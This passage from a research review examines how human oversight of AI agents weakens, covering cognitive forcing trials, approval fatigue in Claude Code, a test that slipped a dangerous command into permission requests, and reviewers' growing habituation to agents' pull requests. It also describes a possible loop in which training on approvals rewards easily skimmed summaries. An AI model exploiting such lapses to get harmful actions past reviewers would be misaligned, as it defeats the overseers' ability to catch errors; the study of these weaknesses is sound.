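Forcing also helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, people who scored high on this trait got the whole replacement right 11 per cent of the time with forcing and 2 per cent without it. For people who scored low, the rates were 6 per cent with forcing and 3 per cent without, which was not a reliable difference. With forcing, both groups were much better at the easier part of the task, finding the ingredient to replace.

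*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested AI explanations that left something out so that people would have to work out the rest. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network. In another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. The AI's suggestions came with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, and fewer still with full explanations.

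This result does not fit easily with the idea that people check more carefully when they have to make an effort. Gaps in a worked example can help students learn a method, but a reviewer only needs to find out whether the answer is right, and she may be able to do that by following a full explanation of a path. The result fits both load theory and the choice account, as does the benefit of highlighted routes through a maze.

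Forcing doesn't always reduce overreliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients were at risk of becoming violent. All three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial of forcing on people with medical training. The 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. Experience made no difference to the results.

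Half the participants saw the AI's classification before they heard the recording. The other half listened, answered and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's classification and could revise their answer. Schlicker and colleagues told everyone that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in testing, but they had set its answers by hand. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen came from a different recording, which was a further sign that something was wrong.

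Average accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last, and answering first did not help overall. In the last block, participants who answered first got 52 per cent right, while those who saw the AI's answer first got 65 per cent. The AI was always wrong in that block and there were only two possible answers, so every mistake agreed with the AI. Participants who answered first therefore ended up agreeing with the AI on 48 per cent of the recordings, compared with 35 per cent for the others.

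The evidence is too weak to conclude that forcing did harm. The difference between the groups changed reliably over the four blocks, but in the last block it was little more than one recording in ten, and individual scores varied widely. A simple comparison of the two averages suggests that a gap this large would appear about 9 per cent of the time if both orders worked equally well. The trial also can't separate the effect of the mismatched pictures from that of the AI's errors.

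The answers participants gave before seeing the AI's were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so the participants had not become worse at listening. This also counts against tiredness as an explanation, even though those who answered first had to classify every recording twice. In the last block, their final answers were less accurate than their initial answers, so they must have replaced some correct answers with wrong ones.

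### When the reviewer can't see who is wrong

Answering first shows a reviewer whether she and the AI disagree, but not which of them is wrong. In the meal experiment, someone who had chosen the rice could look at the picture again and see the rice that the AI had overlooked. A doctor who thinks she heard a murmur can replay the recording, but she may be no more certain the second time and then have to decide whether to trust her own judgement or the AI's.

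Suppose that a doctor is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, and that their mistakes are independent. When there are two possible answers and they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that it is the AI is

$$\Pr(\text{AI right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{a(1-h)}{a(1-h) + (1-a)h}$$

The table gives the results for a doctor who is right 75 per cent of the time.

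| Accuracy of the AI | How often they disagree | Chance that the AI is right when they do |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 27% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0% | 75% | 0% |

A doctor who believes that the AI is 96 per cent accurate should defer to it in about eight of every nine disagreements. If the system is failing, she will accept nearly all of its mistakes until she lowers her estimate of its accuracy, even if she follows the procedure properly and thinks for herself.

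The disagreements ought to change her mind, since in this example they rise from about a quarter of the recordings to three-quarters. Participants who answered first were well placed to notice, because they had just entered an answer that differed from the AI's. But only three people in each group mentioned after the experiment that the system had become less reliable. When Schlicker and colleagues asked directly about changes in the system, 33 per cent of the participants who answered first said they had noticed it becoming less reliable, compared with 42 per cent of the others.

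The participants seem to have blamed themselves instead. Their confidence in their first answers fell over the blocks, although those answers stayed just as accurate, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the reported accuracy of 96 per cent led people to question their own judgement, but say this needs further testing. Their explanation fits the choice account and has little to do with working memory, since a wrong belief about the error rate would lead people to accept wrong answers.

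Feedback on a few recordings would have shown the doctors that their own answers were better than the AI's. Another option is to show a reviewer where her reasoning differs from the AI's. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that contrast the AI's reasoning with the answer a person would probably have given. These explanations improved people's own decision-making skills more than ordinary ones did, without making their decisions less accurate. But they present the person's answer as the misconception, so if the AI is wrong, the explanation could make a doctor even more willing to give up a correct diagnosis.

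Forcing should work better for the developer with the blank-name fix than it did for the doctors. If she predicts that the function will reject three spaces and the agent reports that it accepts them, she can run the code to see which is right. Many outputs can't be tested this way. A reviewer who disagrees with an AI's forecast, or with its reading of an ambiguous policy, may have no way to settle the disagreement before she has to decide.

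### Trivia and word games for tired drivers

Other questions are only meant to keep people alert, so they needn't relate to the task. Researchers have tested them mostly in driving simulators. In *A strategically timed verbal task improves performance and neurophysiological alertness*, Atchley, Chan and Gregersen had students drive for 90 minutes on a straight, nearly empty road. In the verbal task, drivers heard a word every few seconds and replied with the first word that came to mind. Any reply was acceptable, and drivers had almost nothing to remember.

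One group did the task only in the last of nine blocks of about ten minutes each. Another did it throughout the first block and for two minutes in each later one. A third group listened to a radio programme, and a fourth only drove. Each group had ten usable drivers. Atchley and colleagues excluded 29 others because equipment failed or movement spoiled the recordings of brain activity. The table shows how much the car's position in the lane varied, in metres, and how many roadside billboards the drivers recalled afterwards in an unannounced test. Lower variation means steadier driving.

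| | Variation in lane position, last block | Billboards recalled |
|---|---|---|
| No task | 0.55 | 64% |
| Verbal task in last block only | 0.38 | 64% |
| Verbal task in every block | 0.49 | 34% |
| Radio programme | 0.46 | 49% |

The late group's variation had been 0.51 metres in the block before the task began, so their driving became much steadier when they started talking. Their brain activity also showed more alertness. The drivers who had done the task from the beginning showed no such improvement at the end, and they remembered about half as many billboards as those who just drove.

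Steady steering is an imperfect sign of attention. At the start of the drive, when nobody was tired, the drivers doing the verbal task kept a steadier position than those not doing it. Atchley and colleagues suggest that the task distracted them from small movements of the car, so they made fewer unnecessary corrections. But the recordings of brain activity make it more likely that the improvement at the end reflected real alertness.

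Chan and Atchley's *Potential Benefits of a Concurrent Verbal Task When Feeling Fatigued* used a more demanding task. Twelve drivers listened to 20-second stories and retold them. Each person did the 90-minute drive three times, once without stories, once with stories in the last block and once with stories in every block. Again, starting the stories late made driving steadier, and it cut the number of times drivers left their lane from 6.8 in the eighth block to 3.3 in the ninth. This time, drivers were about as steady in the last block when they had heard stories throughout as when the stories had just started. However, with stories throughout they followed the car in front at 109 feet rather than 123, which left them less room to brake.

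Trivia games have produced similar benefits, but only for as long as people play. In one simulator experiment, ten people each did two 140-minute drives, one of them with a trivia game that began after an hour. The game made them more alert and improved their driving immediately, but only while it was running. Another experiment compared trivia with other activities for twelve professional truck drivers. Trivia kept their driving from getting worse, but only while they played. A simple task of reacting to signals made them sleepier, and a working memory task tired them and made them drive more slowly. In a simulator with automated driving, people who used a phone or played trivia drove better while they were doing it, but did not react faster to a sudden event afterwards.

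Load theory can explain why the working memory task did harm. A trivia question mostly draws on long-term memory, and a word association requires even less, so neither should interfere much with driving. But the theory doesn't explain why either should help. Both are extraneous by any definition, since drivers can answer without thinking about the road. The improvements fit accounts of the vigilance decrement in which people with too little to do withdraw their attention. Atchley and colleagues point out that if a long drive had exhausted the drivers' resources, one might have expected an extra task to speed up the decline.

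Steering on a straight road needs little conscious thought, and drivers can talk while they do it. Watching an agent's log at night is more like noticing billboards, because the watcher has to look at words and take them in. If he answered trivia questions all night, he might stay awake but read less of the log. A few minutes of questions when he is most tired might help, although the harmful command could arrive while he is thinking about an answer.

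### The timing and content of a question

Questions that come before the material can also affect attention. Welhaf and colleagues describe two experiments by Pan and colleagues in which people watched a 26-minute lecture. People who took a short test on each part before seeing it rated their attention at 67 out of 100. Those who did unrelated mathematics instead rated theirs at 59 in one experiment and 50 in the other. In the second experiment, people who answered all the questions before the lecture rated their attention at 71, so asking everything at the start worked at least as well as interrupting people throughout. People rated whole segments from memory, which is less reliable than reporting their attention at the time.

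Welhaf and colleagues tested whether such questions work by helping people know what to look out for. They gave some students questions about the coming lecture and others questions about statistics that the lecture would not cover. Mind wandering and learning did not differ reliably between the two groups. Both sets of questions could have helped by reminding students how little they knew, but every student answered one set or the other, so the experiment can't show whether either was better than no questions.

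The content of a prompt seems to matter more when people have to find faults. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants received writing plans and drafts from an AI, some of which contained errors. The prompts either drew attention to the plan's assumptions or asked "what if" something were different. People with the what-if prompts missed errors most often, and people with the assumption prompts missed them least. The difference between these two groups was reliable but small, and no other pair of groups differed reliably.

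A plan's assumptions are a likely place for an error, whereas imagining an alternative can draw a person's attention away from the plan itself. This explanation came after the result, but it fits the experience of the 36 programmers, who mostly made some extra check but often didn't make one aimed at a specific risk. Asking them "Are you sure?" would have helped little, while asking "What happens to the balance if the gym refunds a charge?" would have led many of them to the defect.

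### Questions over hours, and who asks them

If the same prompt appears with every output, people may learn to dismiss it or try to save the effort elsewhere. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people read a conversation and a document, then wrote a correct reply with help from an AI. Forcing people to think before they received the AI's reply did not prevent its false statements from lowering the quality of their work. People who did not have to think first were more likely to use the AI's text in their own. The paper warns that the extra effort may lead people to rely more on AI in later tasks, and recommends forcing only when the AI is not highly confident. That would spare reviewers many interruptions, but it would miss the errors an AI makes with high confidence.

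None of the experiments on AI advice in this section shows what happens after days of such prompts. The meal experiment took people about 15 minutes, and the doctors classified 40 recordings in one session. In the longest test, a 1985 experiment by Drory cited by Atchley and colleagues, people drove a simulated truck for seven hours. Those who periodically read out the distance on the odometer drove better than those who had nothing extra to do. Unlike trivia, this task kept drivers looking at the truck's own instruments. The equivalent for a night watcher would be to report the agent's latest command every so often. But seven hours is only one shift, and someone who had read out log entries every night for a month might be able to do it without thinking about what they meant.

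The experiments also didn't vary who asked. In the lectures and the heart-sound trial, the prompts were part of a fixed procedure, and in the work by Danry and colleagues they came from an AI that had the answer. Reviewers may respond differently to an AI that asks about its own work. If a coding agent asks, "Have you checked that the guest label still works?", the developer may reasonably infer that it has considered the guest label, and perhaps everything else. The agent is also likely to ask about the risks it identified while writing the code. If it never considered a name made of three spaces, it won't ask about one, but a colleague who remembers the last time a blank name got through will ask about that case.

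## Usage records, surveys and interviews

Most of the experiments on AI advice lasted minutes, but companies have records of people working with coding agents for months. These records can show how habits change with experience. They seldom show how many faults there were to find, so it is hard to tell good judgement from neglect. Surveys and interviews add people's own accounts of the work.

### Approving nearly everything

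Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally requests permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of these requests and warns of approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97 per cent.

A high acceptance rate is not enough to show that people are inattentive, because the rate depends mainly on how often the agent asks for something reasonable. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which five are harmful. A perfect reviewer would accept the other 995, and someone who never looked would accept all 1,000. A reviewer who accepts 930 has refused 70, which might include all five harmful requests or none of them.

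The difference between 93 and 97 per cent is also hard to interpret, because the agent may have improved or may have asked about different things. The rate leaves out requests that users have chosen not to see. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have at some point switched off permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer).

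Users reject plans much more often than one-line requests to run a command. They turn down 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't approve everything out of habit. This doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, because unsuitable plans are probably far more common than dangerous commands. If they do look less closely at one-line requests, overload can't be the reason, since a plan has more elements to hold in mind.

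### One dangerous command

To find out whether people notice a harmful request, Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The testers worked on code in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

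The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure, because about 83 per cent of testers approved the command even early on. Overload is also an unlikely explanation, since the command was short and clearly dangerous. Some testers may have seen little reason to check, because the code wasn't theirs and they had nothing to lose. After fifty harmless requests, they may also have stopped expecting a harmful one, as people do when they search for rare targets.

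Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless requests, so we can't tell whether they became worse at recognising danger or less willing to object. It also doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have differed from the others, for example by approving things more quickly. Anthropic was replacing manual approval with an automatic check when it published the results, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. A replication by other researchers would be valuable.

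### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. A "turn" is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent ran without manual approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | about 5% | about 9% |

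In the first row, newer users had fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users had about 750. In the second, newer users had around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, experienced users still supervise the agent, but more selectively.

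The interruptions are weaker evidence of careful monitoring than they seem. Anthropic had its AI model, Claude, sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to carry on alone. If the same shares hold for experienced users, those users stop the agent to inform or correct it in only about three turns out of a hundred. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input however closely the users were watching.

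The two groups may also differ in ways other than experience. Someone who reaches 750 sessions has presumably found the agent useful, and may have been more willing to trust it from the start. Following the same people over time would help rule this out.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct, so fewer interventions don't necessarily mean worse supervision.

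In a sample of actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, people were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Approving every step is less practical when a task has hundreds of steps. The true figures are probably lower, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

### After the agent asks a question

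The agent also stops on its own to ask for clarification. Anthropic reports that it does this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and that on the most complex tasks it asks more than twice as often as users interrupt it. Accounts of the study differ because some give only one of these comparisons; The Decoder, for example, gives only the first.

About half of these stops were clarifying questions, in the sense of asking what the person wants. The agent offered a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of stops and asked about a vague or incomplete request in 13 per cent. In most of the rest, it stopped to gather test results, ask for missing passwords or other access, or get approval for an action.

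Anthropic's study doesn't report what users did after the AI asked them a question. They might have examined the finished code more carefully because the question had drawn their attention to a difficulty, or less carefully because they felt the matter was settled, as people did with AI recommendations. The number of questions can't be used to tell which happened. Researchers could start by comparing how often users tested or corrected the work after sessions with and without questions, but difficult tasks probably lead to more questions and more corrections, so an experiment would still be necessary.

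### Seven months of reviewing agents' code

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of code that coding agents had submitted as pull requests to public software projects. The reviews covered about seven months and came from 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. The table compares the first and last tenths of the reviews when ordered by the reviewer's experience.

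| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Yu and colleagues compared each person's earlier and later reviews and found that the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. About half of the reviewers approved at a higher rate in their later reviews, and 28 per cent approved at a lower rate.

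Reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. In the same projects, the approval rate for changes written by people fell from 37.8 per cent in January 2025 to 29.1 per cent in June. The agents' changes were not getting shorter either. Yu and colleagues conclude that habituation is the most likely explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. They argue that reviewers who had only come to trust the agents more would have kept inspecting the code as thoroughly as before.

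This argument relies too much on comments as a sign of inspection. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to comment on, so better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of the code's quality. They found that approval rose with a reviewer's own experience rather than with the date, which is evidence against a general improvement in the agents. But reviewers who also assign work to an agent may learn to give it tasks it does well, which would also make approval rise with experience.

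The typical delay between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but nearly all of that time could be waiting, so the time records don't show whether reviewers put in less effort. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up, looked for signs of lower effort in the wording of comments. Half the comments had no more than 11 words, and about a quarter had five or fewer, which is too little text to show much about how carefully someone read the code.

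Reviewers now comment less on code, whether or not an AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that by June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36 per cent of the early 2024 rate for changes with traceable AI use and to 46 per cent for other changes. Some of the other changes were probably AI-written too, since people can use AI without leaving a trace. The rate also falls if changes get longer while reviewers write the same number of comments.

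### Twice as many changes and no more reversals

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share accepted into the code fell by about one percentage point. The share that the firm later reverted, or undid, did not reliably change after the order, though one might expect it to rise if reviewers were letting many more faults through.

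The share of changes that were reverted stayed the same, which is some evidence against a collapse in review quality. If developers had begun to approve everything, and the AI's code had been no better than their own, that share should have risen. But the number of changes doubled, so the number of reversals did too, and each reversal can disrupt other people's work.

A steady share of reverted changes can also hide worse reviewing. Suppose that at first 10 per cent of changes are faulty and reviewers miss a fifth of those, so 2 per cent of all changes are faulty and get through. If AI halves the share of faulty changes to 5 per cent, reviewers can miss two-fifths of them and still let through the same 2 per cent. Reviewers would have become twice as likely to miss a fault, but the firm's records of reverted changes would look the same.

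Reversals also depend on someone noticing the fault. Developers often fix a bug with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and a security flaw may stay hidden for years. If people pay less attention to code both before and after accepting it, they will revert fewer bad changes. Researchers could measure review quality more directly by planting errors in a small sample of changes, counting those that reviewers catch, and removing the rest before release.

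### Asking workers whether AI tires them

Surveys can reach people whose work leaves no such records. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026), written by researchers at the consulting firm BCG for *Harvard Business Review*, describes a survey of 1,488 workers at large US companies. According to Search Engine Journal, the survey took place in January 2026 and 41 per cent of respondents were in leadership roles.

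*AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (Axios, 2026) reports that 14 per cent of the AI users surveyed said they had experienced "AI brain fry". The researchers defined this as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Some users described a mental fog, a "buzzing" feeling or headaches.

The wording makes the 14 per cent hard to interpret. Someone who was exhausted for one afternoon and someone who is exhausted every day would both answer yes. The definition also combines using AI with overseeing it. Respondents had to decide for themselves whether AI had caused their tiredness, so a person who blamed a deadline would presumably answer no.

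People whose work involved a lot of AI oversight reported 14 per cent more mental effort, 12 per cent more mental fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload, according to Particle.news's *Harvard Study Finds 'AI Brain Fry' Affecting 14% of Heavy AI Users*. But demanding jobs may involve both more oversight and more fatigue. The differences between occupations aren't clear evidence that oversight is the cause either. ITPro reports that 26 per cent of people in marketing had experienced brain fry, compared with 18 per cent in software engineering, where coding agents are common.

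BCG states that this fatigue can increase errors, but a single survey can't establish that. Tired workers may not be the ones who check least, since a reviewer who reads every line may end the day more tired than one who approves everything. Felt load can also differ from measured load. The students' reactions slowed when they used AI, but their workload ratings hardly changed. Such a survey can help an employer find people who are struggling, but it is a poor guide to how well people review.

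AI may also increase people's workload, leaving them less time for each review. *Human Oversight and Overload* (Garousi, 2026) cites a *Harvard Business Review* article on this intensification of work, which Ranganathan and Ye studied at a firm of about 200 people. Garousi's own evidence on the burden of checking comes from eight sources, seven of them blog posts and similar pieces by practitioners. These show what developers complain about, but people who find reviewing easy have less reason to write about it.

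### Developers describe their checking

*I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026), an observational study of four software engineers in the Philippines, reports that attention fell sharply between planning and review. The engineers used an agent called Cline to write a script that searched and copied Excel files. They examined the task closely at the start and answered the agent's clarifying questions with care. While the agent wrote and ran the code, two of them looked around the room. One, faced with a screen of new text, made the remark that became the paper's title.

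Afterwards, none of the four could correctly say how many functions the script had, and only two could reliably summarise the first function. They had mostly checked whether the Excel file looked right. This was a sensible first check, and a reviewer doesn't need to know the number of functions, but a correct file from one run doesn't show how the script would handle an unusual folder.

Catalan and colleagues describe the effort of answering the questions as possibly germane load and the large amount of text as extraneous load. They measured neither, and classified the load after seeing how people behaved. The moderator had also told the engineers to think carefully about the agent's questions, which may be why they did. With four people and no comparison group, the study can't show whether the questions made the later review less careful. That possibility is still worth studying, because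 people can answer an agent's questions attentively and then pay little attention to the code it produces.

For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people at a Danish software company about a year after it began promoting AI. Some developers said they checked the AI's work line by line because they would have to answer for it. One said the work would go much faster if they weren't responsible for the code. Another said of AI, "It eases the load, but it increases the anxiety of doing something wrong."

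That remark suggests that load alone may not predict attention, because this developer felt less load but had a stronger reason to check. It fits the view that people weigh the effort of checking against the consequences of a mistake. The testers in the experiment with planted commands had little at stake, whereas these developers had their reputations to protect.

The interviewers asked, "How do you avoid becoming complacent?" This question invites people to describe their good habits, and few would tell a researcher that they have none. Alami and colleagues later discussed their findings with 12 of the participants, who generally agreed. This confirms that the researchers understood what people had told them, but the developers' reviews might still be less thorough than they described.

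### Whether oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents not only tires reviewers but also makes them less able to oversee ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", in which she observed that operators of automated systems lose practice at the work and are then least prepared when they have to take over. An agent produces plans, commands and code faster than a person can review them, so the person relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes. As people do less of the work themselves, they lose the skill and the knowledge of the situation they need to spot a fault.

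Mitchell and colleagues add that this could also affect the AI. If a developer trains an agent on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident, easily skimmed summaries. These make careful review less likely, so the next round of approvals is less informative. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, and it depends on developers treating approvals as a sign of success without checking them against an independent measure of quality.

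Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen, and agents are changing too quickly for habits to settle. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but argue that these would not solve the problem, because reading an explanation takes attention that is already running short. They therefore want employers to provide breaks, rotate reviewers and have people regularly do the work without AI.

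The evidence supports parts of this argument better than the whole. The testers' falling refusal rate is consistent with attention declining over a session, and the rising approvals on public projects are consistent with scrutiny declining over months. Neither measures a loss of skill. To argue that skill declines, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on self-reports and on research into other activities, such as an experiment in which people who wrote essays with AI showed less connectivity between brain regions. But someone who writes fewer essays or programs unaided might still get better at recognising an agent's typical mistakes.

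Anthropic's account of experienced users is the main alternative. If these users have learned which actions matter, approving fewer actions one by one could leave them more attention for those that do. Anthropic therefore advises against requiring people to approve every action. But its data can't show that experienced users step in at the right moments, because it estimated the risk of actions only in the records of other companies' agents, where it couldn't tell how experienced the users were.

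Researchers could distinguish the two accounts by planting trivial and serious faults in developers' work, and some in their colleagues' code, when the developers start using an agent and again six months later. If the developers had become more selective, they would miss more trivial faults but catch serious ones as often as before. If they had lost skill, they would miss more serious faults too, even in their colleagues' code and with plenty of time to look.
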